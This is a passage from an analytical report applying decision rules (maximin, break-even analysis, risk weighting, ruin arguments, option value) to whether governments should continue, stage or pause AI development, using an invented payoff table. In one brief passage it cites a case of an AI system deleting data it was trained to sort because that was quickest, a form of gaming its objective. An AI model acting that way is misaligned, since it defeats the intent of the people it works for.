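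The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a simpler case. One option yields 7 in the good scenario and 6 in the bad one, while the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first, which gains one unit in the bad scenario and loses eight in the good one. If the good scenario had a 99% chance, the first option would average 6.99 and the second 14.9. Few people therefore defend maximin for every decision. Its supporters reserve it for special circumstances, and they have argued about which circumstances qualify mostly in debates over the *precautionary principle*, the idea behind "better safe than sorry".

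### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known official version of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a more demanding version at the Wingspread conference. They called for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

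Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes a weak form of the precautionary principle, in which uncertainty is no reason to avoid taking precautions, from a strong form, in which uncertainty is itself a reason to take them. The weak form is easy to accept, because expected utility theory can also be applied without certainty. A government that rejected Staged merely because forecasters disagree about p would violate both forms.

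The strong form requires more but is hard to apply. A government that accepts it knows it should take precautions against AI but can't tell whether Staged is enough. It also has to decide how serious and how likely a harm must be to justify precautions, and any threshold it sets will require serious measures against a harm just above it and none against a harm just below. Gardiner (2006) begins *A core precautionary principle* by complaining that people applaud the principle although nobody is quite sure what it means. Economists and philosophers who wanted a version precise enough for choosing between policies often turned to decision theory.

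Writers on precaution have disagreed about which decision rule to use. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The death of the lake would be a loss of 12 units, and the chemical would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water. Nobody knows whether the lake needs the chemical, would recover without it, or will die anyway. Maximin compares the worst outcomes, which are −17 if the lake is treated and dies anyway and −12 if it is left alone and dies, so it favors leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favors treatment, because the largest possible regret is 5 for treatment and 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considered the maximin answer the precautionary one. Other writers preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through precaution. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and argues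 that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

### The conditions of Rawls and Gardiner

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to argue about justice. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. Rawls thought maximin suited this choice because of three unusual features, and Gardiner turned them into a precautionary principle by adding a fourth:

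1. The planner has no reliable probabilities.
2. The planner cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The alternatives could have outcomes that the planner cannot accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. The first ends with either $100 or being shot, and the second with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner thinks climate change also meets the conditions, and that opponents of climate precautions mostly dispute whether the conditions hold.

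AI comes close to meeting the first condition. The two groups of forecasters started at 0.1% and 25%, and no past cases can show which was right. But Rawls's argument is weaker for a planner who trusts that range, because it is strongest when the planner knows nothing about p.

Continue clearly meets the third condition, because it could lead to extinction. It is less clear whether Staged also has an unacceptable outcome. Staged yields 60 if AI is dangerous, which is much worse than 100 but leaves a society that can carry on. A government that would accept 60 has a reason to reject Continue but no reason, under these conditions, to prefer Pause to Staged.

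The fourth condition excludes invented disasters. Hopster notes that other philosophers have called it an "anti-paranoia requirement" or a "de minimis requirement", after the legal maxim that the law ignores trifles. Matthew Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) gives precedents for each step of an AI catastrophe. AI already beats people at many narrow tasks. One system trained to sort data quickly deleted the data because that was the quickest method. Other species have been going extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. These precedents are a poor basis for estimating a probability, but they are enough to show that the threat is more than a fantasy.

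Phillips-Robins objects that a plausibility threshold reintroduces probabilities. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear plant accident might be acceptable when a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping is not, so a regulator needs numbers to set the threshold and might as well use them for cost-benefit analysis. This is a good objection to the claim that maximin avoids probabilities entirely. But a planner choosing between Continue and Staged would need to know whether p is above 14.3%, and it is much easier to judge whether p is above one in a million.

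The second condition, that gains above the minimum matter little, is the hardest for AI to meet. In the example, a planner who pauses gives up 30 units if AI is safe, and the real gains could include cures for major diseases and much faster economic growth. The earlier calculations showed that extra consumption may justify little extinction risk if its value diminishes quickly, but longer lives can justify much more risk. A planner who cares about the people AI might save cannot easily dismiss those gains.

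The economist Jonathan Aldred has proposed another reading, in which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Extinction might then meet the second condition however large the gains are. But this reading assumes an answer to the main question, whether any benefit could justify a small chance of extinction. The condition also requires a minimum that the planner can secure, so it is not met if a pause could itself end in catastrophe.

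### Sunstein's objections and replies

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers four objections to maximin. The first and weakest is that the argument for maximin is trivial, because nobody would need a special rule to see that society should spend a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe.

The three-policy example shows how small the forgone gain would have to be. Suppose the only options are Continue and Pause, and Continue yields 100 + g if AI is safe. At p = 0.1%, the two policies tie when g is about 0.1. Below that, Pause has the higher expected utility across the whole expert range, so both skeptical and worried experts would pause without maximin. With the example's gain of 30, maximin does affect the decision, but the second condition is then in doubt. Sunstein accepts that precautions are usually expensive and that the real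 question is whether to follow maximin when they are.

The second objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow a worst-case rule. Sunstein replies that this assumes probabilities the planner does not have. Accusing someone of overreacting to a one-in-a-million chance makes no sense if nobody knows that the chance is one in a million. Sunstein concedes that the objection can succeed when the planner knows that p lies in a narrow band of low values, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

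The third objection is Friedman's, that people's choices reveal probabilities for everything and so Knightian uncertainty does not exist. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two dogs make about cars and strangers, but this would not show that the dogs know the odds. The fourth objection, which he finds the most forceful, is that Knightian uncertainty exists but is rare, because regulators can usually at least say that a risk lies between, for example, 1% and 5%. He accepts that this describes most regulation but thinks that there are exceptions and that we are living with some of them.

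Even in the exceptional cases, maximin can waste resources. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for disasters that are very likely to happen.

Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much the planner loses by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, with unknown odds. Maximin would ban it, but losing $10 million is no catastrophe, so a sensible regulator would probably allow the technology. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case, neither has a far better best case, and the planner loses little by being cautious. AI fits the first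 condition much better than the other two. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example.

That conclusion does not require maximin. Sunstein mentions experiments on dividing up goods in which most people chose the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. A planner could treat outcomes the same way. With a floor of 50 units (the floors are this report's own), Continue is unacceptable, and Staged beats Pause at every p in the expert range. With a floor of 70, only Pause remains. The planner still has to justify the height of the floor, but can consider differences between outcomes above it.

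### Break-even analysis

When regulators can put bounds on an uncertain benefit or probability, Sunstein recommends *break-even analysis*. They work out how large the benefit or probability would have to be to justify a policy, then check whether the plausible range lies entirely on one side of that point. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the agency should adopt it, whatever the odds within that range. If a technology costs society $500 million and brings at least $600 million in benefits, the agency should not ban it. The method fails if the possible benefits and harms both range from zero to enormous.

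In the three-policy example, Staged and Pause break even at p = 1/3. The expert range, from 0.1% to 25%, lies below that, so Staged is better than Pause whichever group is right. Break-even analysis therefore rules out Pause, the policy that maximin selects. It cannot settle the choice between Continue and Staged, because their break-even point of 14.3% falls inside the range. A planner who distrusts the range and thinks p might be 40% cannot rule out Pause.

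### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Buchak thinks that limiting maximin to special cases leads to a dilemma. If the rule applies only when the planner cares little about other gains and losses, it is silent about climate change and most other policies. If it applies more widely, the planner has to ignore large costs. Her alternative keeps the probabilities but allows a planner to weight worse outcomes more heavily. For a policy with two outcomes, its value is

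worst payoff + r(1 − p) × (best payoff − worst payoff)

The function r turns the probability of the better outcome into a weight. If r(x) = x, the rule is expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 90% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 81%.

If the planner in the example applies Buchak's formula with r(x) = x², the switch from Continue to Staged comes at p = 7.4% instead of 14.3%, and the switch from Staged to Pause at 18.4% instead of 33.3%. At the experts' average of 12.55%, Staged is worth 105.9, Pause 100 and Continue 99.4. At p = 0.1% the planner still continues, which a maximin planner would never do. The payoffs already include aversion to risk, so a planner who uses Buchak's rule would have to measure the payoffs again.

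In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk aversion supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does. People differ reasonably in how much risk they will accept, and we cannot ask future generations how much they would consent to. Buchak argues that a government should therefore assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. This gives a reason for precaution even when the probabilities are known.

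### The ruin argument

Others argue that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to extinction. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would use the principle only against harm that could spread through a whole system and ruin it beyond recovery. Crossing the road does not qualify, because one pedestrian's death does not cause anyone else's. They also exempt small-scale nuclear power, because an accident would do only local damage. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can cross-breed with wild plants and made up almost 90% of American corn in 2014.

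Taleb and colleagues argue that society must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, partly because such risks add up with repetition. If society takes one-in-10,000 risks of ruin because each looks acceptable on its own, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 of them and exceeds 99% after 50,000.

The arithmetic is correct if the risk stays the same each time, but the risk could fall. If the first risk is 1% and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total never reaches 2%. Whether the risk from AI development stays constant or shrinks this way depends on whether safety improves as fast as capabilities do.

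The argument does help with a problem that Vredenburgh raises in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Releasing one slightly better AI system adds very little risk, so a regulator who judges each release separately may never have a reason for caution. The same releases may justify caution when judged together, and the principle doesn't specify which approach to use. If 200 releases each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is about 18%. With the payoffs used here, a regulator would approve every release separately, although the combined risk favors Staged. Taleb and colleagues would judge the whole series, which seems right if each release makes the next more likely. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will look that far ahead.

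The second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and outweighs any finite benefit, however small the probability of ruin. But a benefit can also last forever. If AI permanently improved human life, or permanently lowered the risk of extinction from other causes, the same reasoning would make that benefit infinite too. Phillips-Robins adds that people accept some risk of death for other things they value, which makes it implausible that extinction is infinitely bad. And if every policy leaves some chance of ruin, every policy has infinite expected harm, so the planner can't use it to rank them.

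Critics of the paper have mostly attacked its example, genetically modified organisms. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) objects that these organisms are not a coherent category. A similar objection would apply to a ban on "AI" that covered both chess programs and systems able to design viruses. The New England Skeptical Society (2014) points out that a world without modified crops would depend more on other technologies, which might be riskier. It also sees no scientific reason to think the crops could cause global ruin.

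So the argument still depends on judging whether ruin is possible. AI may be a better example than modified crops, since many of the researchers who build it think it could cause extinction. But Sunstein observes that earlier writers offered nuclear power and modified crops as good cases for maximin, and that these examples now look badly out of date. That is a reason to be careful about offering AI as another.

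Taleb and colleagues also warn against fighting a threat with new interventions, since these can create new dangers. They prefer to remove the source of the threat. For AI, their advice would favor stopping a dangerous project over building a second AI system to control it.

### Two recommendations for regulators

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, recommends maximin for AI in response to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the risk is too uncertain to regulate. He notes that governments already act on risks they cannot quantify, such as pandemics, and says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. That last claim is a generous reading of the evidence. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers reported in the Australian Treasury lecture, 41%, 47% or 51% gave a figure above 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

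Tokson's two main arguments are also in tension. He justifies maximin by the uncertainty of the risk, but then argues that experts can estimate the risk roughly by multiplying the probabilities of each step. The better those estimates are, the weaker the case for ignoring them. He also recommends much less than maximin would require. Maximin picks Pause in the example, but Tokson praises a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, that is closer to Staged. It would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if its estimated costs outweighed the harm it prevented, which is a cost-benefit test.

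Phillips-Robins rejects both maximin and the idea of deep uncertainty behind it. Someone invited to a restaurant during a Covid outbreak has to go or stay home, and either choice reflects a judgment about the risk. A government that does nothing about a danger is likewise judging that action would cost more than it saves. If human estimates are biased, the remedy is to improve them rather than adopt the precautionary principle, because the intuitions behind that principle are just as prone to bias.

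Phillips-Robins also finds the principle useless in practice. Maximin would reject a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that trials had missed a serious long-term danger. If that danger would harm 5 million people (a number chosen for illustration), the expected harm is 50 people. No pandemic policy removes the worst case, so maximin does not help an official choose between precautions. AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity, so a rule against running catastrophic risks could count against both building it and banning it.

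Phillips-Robins would therefore keep cost-benefit analysis but change how American agencies use it. Agencies would have to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates of the probabilities, and could no longer dismiss a risk just because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. Calculations that rely on tiny chances of enormous losses would still need the supporting qualitative argument described earlier. The Australian Treasury lecture also favors keeping cost-benefit analysis despite Knightian uncertainty, but gives extra weight to preventing extinction because nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.

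This approach is easier to reconcile with the large benefits that AI might bring, but the analyst still has to estimate a probability. In the example, Continue's lead at the experts' average is so small that slightly different weights on the two groups would reverse it. An agency that followed Phillips-Robins's advice could publish the 14.3% threshold between Continue and Staged, along with its own estimate and its reasons for thinking the true probability is above or below the threshold.

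## Including the worst cases of delay

Maximin favored Pause only because Pause is worth 100 whether AI is safe or dangerous. It has that value because the payoffs include disasters that AI might cause but none that might follow from doing without it.

An omission like this distorts a worst-case rule far more than an average. Adding a situation to the list can lower a policy's worst payoff but never raise it, so the policy whose dangers have been studied most tends to look worst. Suppose Pause has a listed payoff of 100 but also a 1% chance of an unlisted disaster with a payoff of 0. Leaving out the disaster overstates Pause's expected utility by 1 unit and its worst payoff, which maximin uses, by 100.

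Bostrom (2026) makes this complaint about the AI debate in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a heart patient, who may also die without the operation.

### A third situation

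Suppose AI could be safe or dangerous, as before, but there is also a third possibility, in which halting AI leads to catastrophe.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Delay is disastrous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 130 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 100 |
| Staged | 120 | 60 | 110 | 60 | 40 |
| Pause | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 130 |

Staged is worth 110 in the new situation because the help from AI arrives late but still in time. Maximin now picks Staged instead of Pause, because the worst outcome is worth 60 under Staged and 0 under both Pause and Continue. Minimax regret, applied to the three situations, also switches from Pause to Staged, because the largest regret of Pause has risen from 30 to 130.

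Let r be the probability of the new situation, and suppose the planner cannot rule out anything from 0 to 10%, while p keeps its range of 0.1% to 25%. The expected payoffs are

- Continue: 130 − 130p
- Staged: 120 − 60p − 10r
- Pause: 100 − 100r

Maxmin expected utility evaluates each policy at the top of both ranges, which gives 97.5 for Continue, 104 for Staged and 90 for Pause. The planner still chooses Staged. If only Continue and Pause are available, however, the new danger can reverse the decision. Without it, the planner chooses Pause, which scores 100 against 97.5 for Continue. Once the upper bound on r passes 2.5%, the planner chooses Continue. A cautious planner would therefore develop AI at full speed if a 3% chance of a disastrous delay seemed credible.

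Under expected utility with these payoffs, the dangers of delay are a strong reason not to halt AI but a very weak reason not to test it. The planner should pause only if p is above 1/3 + 1.5r, so raising r from 0 to 10% moves the threshold between Staged and Pause from 33% to 48%. The same increase moves the threshold between Continue and Staged only from 14.3% to 15.7%.

### Wars and pandemics that AI might have prevented

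Bostrom expects that a well-behaved superintelligence could counter new biological weapons and help governments avoid war. Until one exists, those dangers remain, and he thinks they will grow as other technologies advance. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined, and to increase it if AI is less dangerous.

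Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk over the coming century covers every cause, including AI. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.18% a year. Even if none of that risk came from AI, and superintelligence would have prevented all of it, a pause would, by this rough calculation, have to last about 14 years before the added risk reached 2.5%, enough to matter here.

Waiting one more year can still be a mistake. Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) in which the best time to launch is when the risk from AI is falling only as fast as other risks accumulate. If those other risks total 0.18% a year and safe AI would end them, a planner who puts p at 25% should wait another year only if the wait would cut p by at least 0.14 percentage points. A planner who puts p at 0.1% should not wait, because the whole risk from AI is smaller than one year of the other risks.

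Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a more general version of the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They object that models of this tradeoff usually treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If some dangerous technology already exists, they argue, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. The 2024 version explains that faster progress shortens the time spent at each technology level. If a level carries a 0.2% yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5% over 50 years and 4.9% over 25. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner predicts that a society that stopped at today's level would eventually have a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe.

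The other half of their argument is that richer societies spend more on safety. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model ties danger to consumption, when the worst dangers probably come from technology. The later versions start from technology, which partly answers his objection.

However, the 2024 result concerns speeding up every kind of technology together, and an AI pause would hold back only one while other work, such as vaccine research, continued. These papers are good evidence that technological stagnation is unsafe, but much weaker evidence that a few years without more powerful AI would be a disaster.

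### Less careful developers

A halt could leave AI to authoritarian powers, as Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His second essay adds that carefully built AI may be one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. A pause would also use up a short lead. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

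Lifland sees the short lead as a reason to negotiate a slowdown. Making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and pausing first would show China that the United States was serious.

The danger of delay depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, since the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A national ban lasts longer and could push the work abroad, or into the military if the law exempts national security. An international ban prevents both if everyone complies, but some governments might cheat in secret.

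A leaky pause may also do less harm than it first appears. If one country halts and everyone else carries on, so that the world ends up with Continue after all, the outcome at p = 25% is worth 97.5. That is 2.5 units less than a successful pause and the same as never having paused. The pause backfires only if the new leaders are more dangerous or would put AI to worse use. If they raise the chance of catastrophe to 50%, the outcome is worth 65, and a planner choosing between Continue and Pause should continue if the chance of such a failure is above about 7%.

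If one country pauses for a long time, the best supported of the proposed disasters is that a rival takes the lead, because rivals are close behind and have strong reasons to continue. Estimates of how much more dangerous they would be are mostly guesswork.

### A rushed restart

If researchers stop training more capable models while chips keep improving, the first models after the pause could be far more powerful than the last ones before it. Researchers call this unused potential an *overhang*. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps in ability, because they leave researchers little time to notice what a system is doing and correct it. On this view, a pause that makes jumps more likely would increase that risk.

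AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external halted a steady trend and rapid growth then returned progress to that trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend.

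There are reasons to expect something milder for AI. Jet engine makers did not need racing cars as customers, but chipmakers depend heavily on AI, so a pause would slow chip development too. Investors and skilled workers would leave the field, and the workers would take time to return. AI Impacts compares AI with nuclear power, whose advocates hope that looser rules would make reactors ten times cheaper. Nobody expects the millionfold fall in cost that extending the 1960s trend would imply.

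Still, very few of those graphs show a technology that a government banned and then fully released, so the lack of examples is modest evidence. Lifland's group also expects Anthropic's training delay to have a tiny effect, which implies that developers can make up most of the time lost to a narrow pause. A halt to training alone seems much more likely to end in a jump than one that also covers research and chips.

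AI Impacts' other explanation is that temporary bans rarely end as planned. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and the industry that opposed it has less money. This makes a rushed restart less likely but a permanent ban more likely. A pause cannot both last forever and end in a rushed restart, so a critic who counts both dangers has to divide the probability between them.

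### Deaths while the world waits

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would have cured aging and most diseases, many of the people who die during a delay would have lived. Bostrom's timing model is based on this argument. It counts only people now alive, and under its assumptions launching superintelligence is often the best choice despite a high risk of extinction.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026; not the Barnett of the climate model) says he would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay if it lowered the chance by only one.

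Both judgments hold up if the planner counts lives. A one-year delay that cuts extinction risk by ten percentage points saves an expected 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive, against 62 million deaths during that year. A ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one point saves an expected 80 million, against 620 million deaths over the decade. Barnett puts the deaths over the decade at nearly a billion, which looks high. A delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.8 points per year, assuming that AI could have prevented every death. The dispute is over where a pause would fall between Barnett's two cases of 10 points and 0.1 points per year.

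One way to reduce the toll would be to keep developing medical AI and pause only general-purpose systems. Barnett doubts this would work. More medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI machines, which also needed industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. In his view, only general-purpose AI could speed up everything a cure requires. His point is fair, but it also casts doubt on Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, since factories and hospitals take time to build.

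Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom's version for leaving out future generations, what people want, and whether they consent. He guesses that few people would accept even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he would require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. He has no survey to support the guess, but many people would disagree with the life-counting above, which treats a death from old age and a death in an extinction as equally bad.

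These deaths are the most certain of the four harms of delay, at least if AI medicine works. The loss is also gradual and smaller than extinction, so it belongs in the 30 units that Pause already gives up when AI is safe. A planner who also includes these deaths in the third situation counts them twice.

### Whether ignorance favors either side

Barnett goes further and argues that nobody has shown why caution should be the starting point. In his view, nobody can predict how speeding up or slowing down AI would change the distant future, so such forecasts are a poor basis for decisions. Nobody would enter a devastating war for benefits forecast over the next billion years. He also argues that the scenarios in which AI kills everyone assume it is extremely capable, and that an AI able to invent molecular machines to destroy humanity could use the same technology to cure aging.

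If the long-run effects could go either way, they give no reason to prefer delay. Barnett would therefore base the decision on the effects people can predict, which he thinks favor going faster. He knows of no past case in which general caution before an enormous change clearly proved right, and he sees no reason to think Britain should have industrialized more slowly. Since slowing a whole society requires coercion, he prefers a presumption of liberty.

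To represent equal ignorance in the example, p and r can both range from 0 to 25%. Staged is then best under maxmin expected utility, with a value of 102.5 against 97.5 for Continue and 75 for Pause. An expected-utility planner who puts both probabilities at 12.5% instead picks Continue because of its ordinary gains, which bring its value to 113.75 against 111.25 for Staged. This reasoning is close to Barnett's own. The argument removes the presumption for Pause, but whether Continue or Staged replaces it depends on the decision rule.

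One reply is that the evidence for the two dangers is unequal. None of the tournaments and surveys described earlier included a question about r. Wars and pandemics have a long history and AI takeovers have none, but this supports Barnett less than it might seem to, because delay is disastrous only if a catastrophe happens during the pause and AI would have prevented it. Using Ord's figure, the chance of a catastrophe in ten years is at most 1.8%. If AI would have prevented half of such catastrophes, r is at most 0.9%, too low to move the maxmin planner from Pause to Continue. The danger from rivals could push r above 2.5%, but a planner would need a separate argument for that.

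Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI safer, because aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safe through wide use, as people saw what went wrong and fixed it. That is true, but those accidents always left survivors who could learn from them. So this history supports Staged, which allows limited use and correction, more than it supports Continue.

Another reply is that a planner who considers every imaginable disaster gets no guidance. Staged won under maximin partly because nobody had looked for its worst case. Suppose developing AI in steps shows a hostile government how to build it and gives it time to get ahead. If Staged then yields 0, all three policies have a worst case of 0 and maximin can't choose between them. Maxmin expected utility still gives an answer, but it switches from Staged to Continue once the chance of this fourth situation could be above 5.4%, assuming that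 Continue would still yield 130 there.

A planner can avoid this by applying the same test of plausibility to every disaster, whichever policy it counts against. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would work, provided the planner also applies it to the dangers of pausing. A planner who accepts a loosely argued route to extinction by AI cannot then insist on a detailed forecast of the war that AI would have prevented.

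### Whether a pause can be undone

The strongest reason to treat the two mistakes differently is that extinction is permanent, while a government can end a pause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses this to argue for developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% a century. It grants that humanity might lose access to another galaxy with each year of delay, but says extinction could mean losing the whole cosmos.

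Taken literally, that target assumes waiting carries almost no risk. Even if nine-tenths of Ord's estimate came from AI, the risk from other causes would exceed 0.001% in about three weeks. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during the pause could be as final as an AI disaster. People waiting for a cure could also die during the pause, which for them would be just as final.

The pause might also become hard to end. Bostrom suggests two ways this could happen without anyone planning it. People tend to give far more weight to immediate dangers than to later ones, so they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives. And if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait, even as one generation replaces another.

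The record of temporary research halts is mixed. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The halt ended after a conference the following year, and researchers got most of their freedom back, which is encouraging for a short pause with a clear purpose. But AI Impacts notes that the rules are still stricter than before the halt. Even a ban that lasts 50 years differs from extinction, because a later government can repeal it if civilization survives.

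A worldwide police system might be harder to repeal. Belrose thinks enforcing a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny so much that the pause would do more harm than good. Bostrom also lists totalitarian control as a possible result. Neither gives a probability. The danger would depend on how long the pause lasted and how closely governments had to watch people to enforce it. Inspecting a few large data centers would be much less intrusive than policing every computer, though Bostrom warns that dangerous AI might eventually run on ordinary consumer hardware.

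Reversibility therefore deserves weight, but how much depends on the design of the pause. In the example, reversibility would raise the payoff of Pause when delay is disastrous, because the government might notice the danger and restart in time. If that raised the average payoff in this case from 0 to 50, the planner choosing between Pause and Continue would keep pausing until the upper bound on r passed 5% instead of 2.5%. Lifland's proposal includes such an exit, under which the United States would resume development if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

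Even an easily reversible pause has to accomplish something before it ends. Barnett points out that delay does nothing for the distant future if it merely postpones the same transition. Suppose a government halts AI for five years and then restarts with p still at 25%. About 310 million people will have died in the meantime, some of whom AI might have saved. Whether the pause is worth it depends on what researchers could learn in those five years.

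## Valuing the chance to wait and learn

If researchers would learn something useful during a five-year halt, waiting can maximize ordinary expected utility. Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s for forests and other natural areas. It gives a version of the precautionary principle that needs no worst-case rule, but it needs a probability, which the Rawls–Gardiner conditions do not. It also assumes that the planner can learn without first taking the dangerous step, and economists who study AI disagree about whether this is possible.

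### Why an irreversible step should clear a higher bar

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether a government should develop a natural area when it can't undo development but can still develop preserved land later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice, whether to build a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. An analyst who replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average will approve such projects too often, even if society doesn't mind risk, because the average leaves out the chance to change plans when better information arrives.

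In the three-policy example, suppose that nobody can undo Continue and that the government puts p at 12.55%, the average of the two groups' forecasts. Continuing now is worth 113.7. Suppose the government could instead wait, at a cost of 5 units, and find out for certain whether AI is dangerous. It would then continue if AI is safe and pause if it is dangerous, so waiting is worth

0.8745 × 130 + 0.1255 × 100 − 5 = 121.2

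If the government learned nothing by waiting, it would continue anyway and end up with 108.7 units. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between these two values of waiting, here 12.55 units, *quasi-option value*. It equals the 12.55% chance of danger times the 100 units that a warning would save. The government should wait if waiting costs less than 12.55 units, and otherwise continue at once.

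Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that the value of the chance to learn can never be negative, but the net benefit of waiting can be. Arrow and Fisher wanted analysts to count the loss of that chance as one of the costs of an irreversible project, but they never claimed that such projects are always wrong.

The value of waiting still depends on p. If waiting to learn the truth costs 5 units, it beats every immediate policy when p is between 5% and 83%. Learning the truth is worth only 0.1 units to the skeptics, who put p at 0.1%, but 17.5 units to the worried group, who put p at 25% and would otherwise choose Staged.

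Real research might also miss some dangerous systems. If it never raises a false alarm, its value at p = 12.55% is proportional to the share of dangerous systems it detects. That share must be at least 40% to justify a wait that costs 5 units.

### Learning that requires a trial

Waiting is pointless if deploying AI is the only way to find out whether it is dangerous. The government would lose 5 units by waiting and then face the same choice with the same p.

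Environmental economists had this argument in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished *dependent learning*, which requires development, from *independent learning*, which does not. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site contains oil. But biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting down the forest, and they will learn more if it is left standing. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was usually more relevant to environmental damage, but accepted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

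How much development the chance to learn justifies depends on how quickly the lessons arrive. If a very small project reveals everything, the planner should build only that and wait for the results. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume instead that a larger project is more likely to reveal the truth, and that the truth may also emerge without any project. The planner then often does best to develop part of the area. If the planner would otherwise have developed everything, the chance to learn from a trial can lead to more preservation.

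A limited AI trial could work the same way. Suppose it costs 5 units and reveals whether AI is dangerous, but if AI is dangerous, the trial has a 10% chance of causing the disaster it is meant to detect. At p = 12.55%, the trial is worth 120.0, still better than continuing at once. It stops being worthwhile only when its chance of causing the disaster exceeds about 60%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a government would stop after a bad result.

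*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar comparison for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. It can learn from a pilot, which costs money but doesn't require a full commitment. The worst result of a failed pilot is usually a wasted budget, so trials are much easier to justify here than for a system that might escape control.

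### When better information calls for more caution

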